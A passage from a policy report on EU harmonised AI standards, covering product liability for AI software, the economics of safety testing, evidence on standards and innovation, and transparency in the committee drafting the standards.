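| Fine for breaking product law | The saw does not meet the legal requirements | The authority must presume that it does, for the requirements in Annex ZA |
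| Compensation for a defective product | The saw was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the injury | Evidence that the saw was safe |
| Compensation for negligence | The firm was careless, and this caused the injury | Evidence that the firm took care |
| Contract claim by a shop that bought the saws | The saws were not as good as the contract or sales law required | Depends on national law |

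The presumption of conformity applies directly only to fines. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a large provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Contract disputes

In the leading case on contracts, the builder James Elliott Construction sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied crushed rock for use under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The centre's floors and ceilings had cracked, and the builder had spent €1.5 million on repairs. An Irish court blamed the cracks on pyrite in the rock, a mineral containing sulphur. It found that the rock did not meet the harmonised standard, EN 13242, and that the supplier had breached its duty under Irish sales law to deliver goods of adequate quality.

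Irish Asphalt appealed. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Irish judges had to presume that rock made to the standard was of adequate quality, and whether only the tests named in the standard, carried out at the time of supply, could prove otherwise. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that national courts did not have to apply the presumption in such a dispute, because its purpose was to let construction products circulate freely in the EU. The standard also did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the rock.

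The ruling may not apply fully to AI, because the judges relied on the old construction law aiming only to remove barriers to trade, and the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. But those aims give a court little more reason to protect a supplier from its customers, and Article 40 of the Act does not extend the presumption to private claims.

A standard can also expose a provider to liability. DIN, the German standards body, points out that a voluntary standard becomes binding if the parties write it into their contract. If an employer's contract for hiring software requires EN 18286, a provider that fails to keep the required test records breaches the contract even if the software works well.

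### No-fault liability for AI software

Since 1985, EU law has let people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The original 1985 directive left some doubt about whether software counted as a product.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that doubt by covering software, whether a company sells it on a device or provides it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) state that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

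The new rules cover products that companies first supply or put into use in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, but legislators corrected it in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known public progress. Some have probably finished since. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

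Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including relevant product safety requirements, foreseeable use and whether the product can keep learning after sale.

Breaking a safety rule has a stronger effect, because Article 10(2)(b) requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The customer who lost a finger would benefit from this presumption if the saw's guard breached the rule on moving parts, but not if the saw was only too noisy. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence.

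The requirement has to be mandatory, so departing from a voluntary standard does not by itself create a presumption of defect. But under the recitals, a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation is in relevant breach. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, so once that duty applies, a provider that omits logging could find it harder to defend an injury claim. It is less clear whether breaching Article 17, the quality management duty that EN 18286 supports, would count. That duty governs the provider's work, so a court might not consider it a product safety requirement.

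A company that complies with every safety requirement gets no opposite presumption that its product is safe. Such a presumption would have been hard to reconcile with Article 7, under which people may be entitled to expect more safety than the detailed rules require, especially when those rules fail to cover a hazard. The company also already has an advantage, because the claimant normally has to prove the defect. Before adopting the 1985 directive, legislators rejected a suggestion to treat compliance with a standard as initial evidence that a product had no defect.

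It is still uncertain how the AI Act's presumption of conformity interacts with liability law. If a claimant argues that an AI system breached Article 15 of the Act, the provider might respond that the court must presume conformity because the system meets a cited harmonised standard. *James Elliott* suggests that the court would not have to, but that case concerned a contract, not an injury.

### Mandatory rules and undiscoverable defects

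Under Article 11, a company can escape liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A saw-maker could use this defence if the law itself prescribed a guard that jams, but the defence would probably fail if only the harmonised standard described that guard, because the company was free to choose another design.

The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised in *James Elliott* that manufacturers can prove compliance by means other than a harmonised standard, so the standard does not force them to make a defective product. This remains true even though the same judgment held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, which a company might cite to argue that the standard is a legal requirement.

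The other important defence requires the company to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. According to the recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew, so showing that a standards committee overlooked the hazard is not enough.

Suppose researchers publish a way to disable an AI toy's safety filter six months before the toy goes on sale. The maker never reads the paper, and no standard mentions the attack. If the attack then leads the toy to harm a child, the maker will struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Knowledge that emerges after the sale can also count, because this defence covers the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, including any time when it can still update the software.

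Countries may differ on this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products.

### How courts have weighed compliance

Two English cases against DePuy, the maker of the ASR hip, show how much meeting a standard can help a manufacturer defend itself. In *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2016), Anthony Wilkes sought compensation because the steel stem of his artificial hip broke three years after surgery. The relevant standard required a stem to survive five million cycles of a load peaking at 2.3 kilonewtons. DePuy had tested six stems at a peak of 3.3 kilonewtons, two of them for ten million cycles, and none had broken.

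The judge said that meeting a mandatory standard was evidence of safety in the respects it covered, and could carry considerable weight, but was not a complete defence. He decided that the stem was not defective, partly because of DePuy's extra testing and the fracture rate of only 0.004% at that part of the stem. The changes Wilkes's expert proposed might also have caused other problems, such as the need to remove more bone.

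In *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), in the High Court of Justice, 312 people sued over another of the company's artificial hips, the Pinnacle Ultamet. They said metal debris had damaged the tissue around the joint. The judge agreed that compliance could be relevant, but only if the standard concerned the alleged defect. If a child could choke on part of a toy, meeting every toxicity standard would not help the maker.

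No standard directly addressed reactions to metal debris, because nobody knew how to write a specification that would reduce them. Compliance with standards therefore mattered less than it had for Wilkes's stem. DePuy still won, because the claimants could not prove that its hip was materially more likely than comparable ones to fail within ten years.

Both judges applied British law based on the 1985 directive, and courts in the EU don't have to follow their rulings. Kennedys, the law firm that represented DePuy, expected *Wilkes* to reduce speculative claims over products that had regulatory approval and met appropriate standards. The firm had an interest in presenting the case that way, but its prediction is plausible. If compliance makes claims harder to win, lawyers will take on fewer of them, and the standard will protect companies in practice even though it isn't a formal defence.

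Meeting a standard will probably help AI providers less in court than it helped DePuy. The stem standard set a specific load and number of cycles, while EN 18286 lets the provider choose its own pass mark. The judge in *Wilkes* also gave weight to close scrutiny by expert regulators with full information. Most providers of listed high-risk AI systems will assess their own products, so a court will have no such scrutiny to rely on in their cases.

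DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), from the umbrella body for German accident insurers, reproduces a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on airbags that inflated by mistake. The court held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, within reason. Industry custom may fall short of that. By the same reasoning, a technical standard is only a minimum if technology has moved beyond it. DIN likewise says that following its standards does not free a company from liability, but is an important step in proving that it acted properly.

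### When does an extra test pay for itself?

Suppose the saw-maker has met the standard and is considering more tests, in which ordinary users cut thin strips of wood. The tests and the resulting changes to the guard would cost €200,000 and prevent €1 million of expected harm. Society would gain €800,000. But if the firm only considers its own finances, it will compare the cost with the part of the harm it expects to pay for. The tests are worthwhile for the firm if:

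Share of the harm the firm expects to bear × €1,000,000 > €200,000

The firm's share of the harm must therefore be above 20%. That may be hard to reach, because victims don't always claim, claims don't always succeed, and compensation may not cover all the harm. If victims who suffered half of the harm bring claims, 60% of those claims succeed, and successful claims recover 80% of losses, the firm bears 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the harm.

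A full shield would block every claim against a firm that met the standard. A partial shield would treat compliance as evidence, as the English judges did. Assume that this reduces the success rate from 60% to 40%:

| Protection for a firm that meets the standard | Claims that succeed | Share of harm the firm bears | Compensation the tests would save | Do the tests pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shield | 0% | 0% | €0 | No |
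| Partial shield | 40% | 16% | €160,000 | No |
| No shield | 60% | 24% | €240,000 | Yes |

The firm may also worry about its reputation. If the tests would prevent €60,000 in lost sales, their total value under a partial shield rises to €220,000 and they become worthwhile. Under a full shield they are worth only €60,000, so the firm would still skip them. Reputation matters most when customers can tell which product caused the harm.

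These invented figures are close to the threshold, so small changes reverse the result. If the tests cost €20,000, the firm would run them even with a partial shield and no concern for its reputation. The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in real markets.

A shield can also improve testing, because it rewards careless firms for reaching the standard. Suppose a competitor runs none of the standard's tests, which would cost it €300,000 and reduce its expected harm from €2 million to €1 million. With no shield, it pays compensation for 24% of the harm whether or not it meets the standard, so the tests would save it only €240,000 and it would skip them. With a partial shield, meeting the standard would cut its expected compensation from €480,000 to €160,000, a saving of €320,000, so the tests would be worthwhile.

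Full protection from liability would give the competitor an even stronger reason to meet the standard, but the risk of paying compensation would no longer give it a reason to do more than the standard requires. If authorities reliably fined firms that ignored the legal requirements, the competitor would have a reason to test even without protection from injured customers' claims.

### Combining regulation with liability

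Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, because each company can choose the precautions that suit its product. It also saves administrative costs, since courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for all the harm they cause.

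Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together, and that meeting a regulation should not generally free a company from liability. A regulator usually sets one minimum for many companies, some of which pose unusually high risks. Liability gives those companies a reason to do more. In a second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that a regulator can set a lower minimum when liability also applies than when regulation applies alone.

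Later economists gave other reasons to combine liability and regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), found that under negligence law, companies can take too little care when they are unsure how much a court will demand, and that a regulatory minimum can correct this. Schmitz, in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), found that the combination can help when companies differ in wealth, because liability influences those that can afford to pay damages and regulation sets a minimum for the rest.

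The best argument for protecting companies that meet a standard from liability is that courts also make mistakes. A judge who knows how an accident happened may overestimate how easy it was to foresee, and companies may respond with expensive tests that add little safety. With a clear standard, they would know when they had done enough. This argument is strongest for a detailed, current standard that covers the hazard in question, and weak for a process standard such as EN 18286.

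### Where liability adds little pressure to test AI

The new directive doesn't cover some of the most important harms from AI. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The recitals exclude claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. If hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, they cannot claim lost wages under the directive and would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

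The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal the Commission made in September 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* (2025), it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm.

In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) made this official on 6 October. Fault-based claims therefore still depend mainly on national rules of proof, which differ between countries.

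Liability also gives providers less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people. If an AI system causes 100,000 people to lose €10 each, the total is €1 million, but few will go to court for €10. If only 5% of the harm leads to successful claims, preventing it saves the provider €50,000, so a €200,000 test would cost more than it saves. Group claims can help, but only if a law gives the victims a right to compensation.

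The new directive does more to solve problems of proof when AI physically injures someone. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, and the patient's treatment starts too late. The patient may not know how the system works or whether the developer tested it on similar scans. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the system was defective.

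Even with this evidence, the patient may find it excessively difficult to explain why the system failed. The European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of technology that can create this difficulty. In such cases, Article 10(4) requires the patient to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. These rules should increase the share of harm that developers expect to pay for, and so make extra tests more worthwhile.

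They also make test records more important. A developer that follows EN 18286 will have a written plan, a pass mark and results that a court can examine. Thorough records could help the developer defend against a claim, while a low pass mark or an ignored failure could help the patient. Some developers might avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results, but this would give them little protection under no-fault liability, because a company can be liable for a defect it never looked for.

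Liability gives a company the least incentive to prevent harm when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing €100 million of damage, so the expected harm is again €1 million. Its developer has €5 million in assets and no insurance. Even if the developer is certain to lose in court, it can pay only €5 million, so its expected loss is 1% of that, or €50,000. A €200,000 test that removed the risk would cost the developer more than it saved. The developer would need more than €20 million in assets for the test to save it money.

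The directive does not allow contracts or national laws to cap a company's liability, but that doesn't help victims if the company has no money left. Elisabeth Schmitt faced this problem with PIP, the insolvent breast implant maker. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies, but these schemes give a developer no reason to run the test unless companies pay into them according to their risk. An insurer could give developers a reason by charging less for better-tested systems, but the directive does not require companies to buy insurance.

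## Did harmonised standards help or hinder innovation?

Standards seem to have made it cheaper to develop familiar kinds of product and sell them across the EU, but makers of new kinds of product often found that no standard covered their products. The evidence for both effects is thin. Researchers have measured how approval rules and liability affect innovation much better than how standards do. They have least studied innovation in test methods, the kind of innovation that matters most for AI safety evaluation.

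### New products

Suppose the saw-maker develops a saw whose blade drops below the table the moment it touches skin, so it needs no guard. The cited standard only has tests for guards, so the firm must devise its own test, defend it to the authorities and pay a notified body. A competitor with an ordinary guard avoids all of this, so the new saw might make less money even if it prevents more injuries.

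The same standard also helps the firm, which can copy the clauses on insulation instead of researching electric shock, and put its engineers to work on the blade. The European Commission expects harmonised standards to reduce the risk of legal challenges for AI providers. Foucart and Li's *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* describes a similar division in earlier research. Some economists treat standards as a source of written knowledge and good practice, while others argue that standards reduce the variety of technologies and leave buyers with less choice.

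### New tests

A standard can affect test methods differently from products. Suppose a cited standard for hiring software specifies a bias test that costs €20,000, and a testing firm then invents a better one that costs €30,000. A provider could switch to the better test for an extra €10,000 if there were no standard. But to keep the presumption of conformity, it must still run the old test, so adding the better one costs the full €30,000. It could drop the old test, but would then have to prove on its own that the software complies.

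A process standard such as EN 18286 names no tests, so it doesn't favour an existing method. It should bring testing firms more customers, but some of those customers will probably choose the cheapest test that satisfies an auditor.

The older sectors provide a few cases but no systematic data. Better tests for excavator visibility, hip implant wear and toy magnets all arrived after people had been hurt. Skin irritation tests using reconstructed human skin are an exception, since their main attraction is that they spare animals. Failures attract more attention than routine revisions, so these cases may make committees look slower than they usually are.

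Timing probably matters too. A committee may choose a poor test if it fixes one too early, but if it waits too long, each firm has to invent its own. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that researchers have often described both dangers but have not systematically studied how timing affects innovation. It suggests that findings on standards may conflict because studies don't specify how mature the technology was.

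### German firms in certain and uncertain markets

Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, come closest to measuring the effect of standards separately. They used the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms across Europe about their innovation. Their outcome was innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends. The results depended on how uncertain the firm's market was:

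| Market uncertainty | Effect of formal standards on innovation efficiency | Effect of regulation on innovation efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lower | Higher |
| High | Higher | Lower |

Blind and colleagues base their explanation on information asymmetry and regulatory capture. In an uncertain market, regulators know much less about the technology than the firms that write standards together, so regulations are more likely to be badly designed. In a settled market, regulators can catch up, and the greater danger may be that established firms use the standards committee to put competitors at a disadvantage.

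This is encouraging for AI standards, since the AI market is very uncertain. But a harmonised standard doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is voluntary yet gets much of its influence from the law it supports. Survey data also make it hard to rule out other differences between the firms. Efficiency is only one aspect of innovation, because a firm might get more for its money by making small improvements to existing products.

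That last point may explain why a later review, the Innovation and Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), was less favourable. It concluded that standards promote incremental change in mature industries but may restrict radical innovation in volatile markets. Both findings could be true, since a standard in a fast-changing market could save each firm money and still lead them all towards similar products.

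### What machinery makers reported

The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of the Machinery Directive covered innovation as well as safety. Of the 405 survey respondents, 30% were based in Germany. Small and medium-sized firms made up 46% of the industry respondents but 98% of the businesses in the sector.

About 80% of respondents thought that innovation in machinery had increased over the previous decade. Cheap sensors and internet connections were changing machines at the same time, so this doesn't show that the directive helped. A smaller group of 80 to 90 respondents judged how well the directive suited new technology. About 60% said it had largely or entirely taken account of innovations when it was introduced, and 56% said the same of later innovations. Only 49% expected it to do so over the next ten years.

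Those answers concern the directive's broad goals. On the standards, respondents complained that committees were too slow to keep up with new technology. They listed gaps in areas such as collaborative robots, which work alongside people, and additive manufacturing, which includes 3D printing. The European Commission agreed that no harmonised standard fully covered 3D printers, but pointed out that standards already existed for some of the other areas.

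Companies were much more positive about savings. Of 35 industry respondents, 94% said having one standardisation procedure instead of 28 national ones saved time and money to a large extent. Of the 32 who answered a question on self-certification, 84% said it greatly reduced certification costs.

The cost estimates don't clearly support that second answer. The evaluation collected figures from 29 companies on their most recent assessments. On average, self-assessment took 1,393 working days and €105,000 in other costs, while a notified body's type examination took 33 days and €275,000. At the evaluation's average labour cost of €135.20 a day, the totals are about €293,000 and €279,000. Staff costs may have used up most of what these companies saved in fees by self-assessing.

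That comparison is rough because the companies probably used the two routes for different machines. They also had more than 10,000 employees on average, so a small firm's costs could be quite different.

The whole evaluation also relied mostly on responses from companies that were already selling machines, along with authorities, trade associations and users. A firm that abandoned a promising design because no standard covered it would have had little reason to reply, so the evaluation probably missed such cases.

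### Better evidence on medical devices

Economists have studied innovation in medical devices more rigorously, because rules have differed between countries and types of device. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compares the EU and US markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. It uses monthly prices and quantities from many hospitals in both markets from 2004 to 2013.

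Notified bodies in the EU checked that a stent was safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. The two markets looked very different:

| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents a doctor could choose from | 39 | 11 |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% of those the FDA approved |
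| Average number of patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in the EU ten months before the United States, and 81% of the EU's stents never reached the United States. Judged by the number of new products, the EU's lighter rules look better for innovation.

Grennan and Town then looked at how European doctors used the stents. Some of the stents were going through American trials while already on sale in Europe. Over time, hospitals used those stents more, and their use became steadier. The other stents showed neither pattern. The most likely explanation is that doctors learned from the American trials which stents worked well.

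The economists modelled the market and estimated that longer trials before sale could have increased the total benefit from stents in the EU by 3–7%. In the model, the best trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required, and the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy. Europeans also benefited from trials that American law required. If the United States had required as little testing as the EU, the benefit in the EU would have fallen by 6.4%.

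More testing therefore reduced the number of new products but made the remaining ones more valuable, because doctors knew which to use. Grennan and Town urged care in drawing broader conclusions from stents in a post for an LSE blog. Both systems also had a safety requirement, so the comparison can't show what happens when safety tests differ.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined how long the FDA took to approve new high-risk devices. The first company to enter a new category waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants. Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a device to market. The technology's novelty made little difference to the wait, but approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the delay occurred because the regulator had not yet settled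 what evidence to ask for.

Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where early entrants had an advantage. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern notes that drugs are fairly uniform and that regulators have handled them for decades. AI systems are more like devices in this respect, because a hiring tool and a tumour detector need very different evidence.

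Lighter approval rules can also encourage innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied occasions when the FDA deregulated some types of device but not others. The quantity and quality of new technologies increased in the deregulated types relative to the rest, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is compatible with the stent study, because regulators may require too little evidence for one kind of device and too much for another.

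Liability can hold back innovation even when the inventor isn't the one at risk. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined a sudden rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers for implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits against device makers reduced the number of new devices but appeared to make firms develop safer ones. The polymer case suggests that a company selling language models might refuse to supply medical firms if the legal risk exceeded the revenue.

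None of this work isolates harmonised standards:

| Study | What it measures | Does it separate the effect of standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and colleagues | Effects of formal standards and regulation | Yes, but not for harmonised standards in particular |
| European Commission | Opinions about a directive and its standards | No |
| Grennan and Town | Effect of requiring more evidence before approval | No |
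| Stern | Approval delays for first entrants | No, though published guidelines resemble standards |
| Rogers | Effect of relaxing approval rules | No |
| Galasso and Luo | Effect of liability risk | No |

### What AI companies expected

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards*. These ranged from five to about 4,000 employees and included the French AI developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Most small providers of high-risk systems said the requirements would make it disproportionately hard for them to grow. Some established healthcare and legal technology companies thought regulation might increase customers' trust.

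The companies' cost estimates ranged from about €100,000 to €300,000 a year. At the lower end, they expected to pay about €100,000 for compliance staff and to use 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. For a start-up with fewer than 20 employees, that is a lot of money and attention to divert from the product. The estimates are loose: the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*, an article about the same interviews, gives a starting figure of about €200,000 for small and medium-sized firms.

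In objecting to the original deadline of August 2026, most of the companies also said that implementing a single standard normally takes 12 months. Now that the deadline has been postponed, providers of systems for the listed sensitive uses have nearly 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of their duties. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in May 2027, they will have only about seven months to implement it.

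The complaints about testing are more revealing than the cost figures. Companies didn't know what evidence would be enough, particularly on bias and robustness. One manufacturer could easily document how it had developed its AI system but was unsure which methods it could use to validate its performance. EN 18286 leaves much of that problem unsolved.

Kilian and colleagues recommend standards that set performance targets instead of prescribing processes or particular technologies. This would give product designers more freedom in how they meet a target, but a target needs an agreed method of measurement, so the test itself could become harder to replace. Kilian and colleagues also warn that authorities may treat a decision not to use a standard as a sign that the product breaks the law, although the law doesn't allow that inference. If authorities do this, companies will be reluctant to try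 a better method even when they can justify it.

These interviews are useful for finding problems but not for measuring how common or expensive they are. The study doesn't explain how the 23 organisations were chosen, and companies facing a new rule have a reason to emphasise its cost. The cost estimates were forecasts made before the Commission had cited any AI standard. They cover the AI Act's requirements as a whole, so they include some testing and documentation that companies would pay for even if there were no standards.

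The interviewers had their own interests. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. A testing company can gain from detailed requirements that an association's members would rather avoid. CertifAI and other testing organisations were also helping develop a voluntary AI quality standard through Mission KI, an initiative funded by the German government. Testing firms may therefore contribute new methods to standards, but they have a reason to favour the tests they already sell.

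A second small study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), found similar concerns. It used 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, chosen to cover a range of views. They broadly supported the AI Act's aims but worried about how it would work in practice.

### When products and tests both change quickly

The device studies suggest that clear expectations could help AI companies, especially those making the first product of a new kind. A provider that knows what evidence an authority will accept can plan for it, even if the requirement is demanding. This fits Stern's findings and the complaints from AI companies, and is a reason to want standards more specific than EN 18286.

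The stent study supports requiring more tests only if the tests are informative. A stent trial measures what happens to patients, which is what doctors want to know. Many AI evaluations show less directly how a system will behave in use. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists immature evaluation methods, systems' random variation and their dependence on data among the reasons why AI is hard to standardise. If a standard required a test that predicted real failures badly, companies would bear the cost and delay of testing but learn little from it.

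Such a test could also be hard to replace, because companies would have to pay for any better test on top of it. That extra cost could slow improvements in testing, even though new models can make an old test too easy within months.

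## Who writes the tests, and how quickly can a bad one be corrected?

Experts from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups write the AI standards, but the public cannot find out who most of them work for. If a cited standard contains a bad test, the Commission can end the test's legal effect in about nine to twenty months, judging by two earlier cases. Replacing the test with a better one can take far longer.

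### Who sits on the AI committee

Experts join JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, through their national standards bodies. A Danish researcher who wanted to change the draft on accuracy would apply to the Danish body. The researcher could then propose a test in a working group and argue for it, but only the national bodies vote. They collect comments on a draft during the public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote afterwards, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight.

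This can go on for years, and somebody has to pay for the expert's time. EU law singles out four kinds of organisation for financial support because they might otherwise be absent. The European Commission described their role in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grants per year, all sectors | Role in JTC 21 |
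|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

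The Commission says that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs, but that the length of the process and the cost of taking part are still among their main difficulties. Some groups outside this scheme also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies.

Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced the first AI standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC report that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed from the beginning.

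In March 2025, the standards bodies' inclusiveness task group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. In the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. These figures seem to conflict with the view of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which still considers the committee "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

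That majority depends on who the "independents" are. A self-employed consultant might count as independent while working mainly for a technology company, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company that can spare an engineer for two days a week will probably draft more clauses than a charity whose expert attends one meeting a month. Outsiders cannot examine the results, because they are on the standards bodies' closed online platform.

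The Commission defends industry's central role in writing standards by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. The people who build hiring software often know best how it fails, but their employers will have to pay for whatever tests they write into the standard.

Some of the choices are ethical rather than technical. Suppose the committee had to decide how much more often hiring software may reject women than men before it fails a bias test. A statistician can say how to measure the difference, but how much of it to tolerate is a question of fairness. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that legislators should not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. But if neither the law nor a standard sets the limit, each provider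 sets its own, as EN 18286 now allows.

### What outsiders can see

In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (case C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request. Before the ruling, anyone who wanted to read a standard generally had to buy it or find a library that had it.

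The Commission reads the ruling as covering only cited standards. On that reading, the ruling applies to EN 18286 but not yet to the drafts on risk management or cybersecurity. Anyone can comment on those drafts during the public enquiry, but the earlier versions, contributions and minutes stay private. The standards bodies' rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what or whom a speaker represents, unless the official minutes include that information.

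The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that the member list and minutes could not be shared widely because of data protection and copyright. The group then formally requested the minutes of one working group and the experts' affiliations. In August 2025, the Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Its answer about the minutes is weak, since five officials from the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to the platform where the standards bodies upload them. Its answer about the affiliations is stronger, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

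Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would shut out every expert from a company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but it gives little reason not to name their employers.

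Anjinho pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she called these issues significant because the standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

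The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to seek more openness in the standards bodies' work. The Ombudsman cannot enforce such a request, and the standards bodies are private organisations.

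### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

The timetable has slipped repeatedly, as an official timeline, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), records in its October 2026 update:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
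| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286 |

EN 18286 took 41 months to get from the request to the first citation, compared with 23 months for the toy magnet test. But the magnet test was a short addition to an existing standard, and the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, so EN 18286 was fairly quick by comparison. It was late mainly because legislators set the AI Act's start date before anyone knew how long the standards would take.

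The measures of October 2025 let drafts skip the formal vote and also changed who writes them. CEN-CENELEC told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The aim was to make the standards available by the end of 2026. Most now look unlikely to be ready by then, since the drafts on data, bias and accuracy were still in preparation at last report.

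CEN-CENELEC defends the group by saying that its experts were already active in the committee, that the four supported organisations were consulted and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. But the most active experts tend to be those whose employers give them the time, so a small group drawn from them could make the existing imbalance worse. It is also easier to shape a test during drafting than to overturn it in final comments.

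Skipping the vote can also leave a known flaw in the published standard. Suppose an equality body points out during the enquiry that a bias test checks women and older applicants separately and so misses discrimination against older women. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the drafters can leave the comment for the next edition. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard or restrict the citation. If it does neither, providers that use the flawed test get the presumption of conformity.

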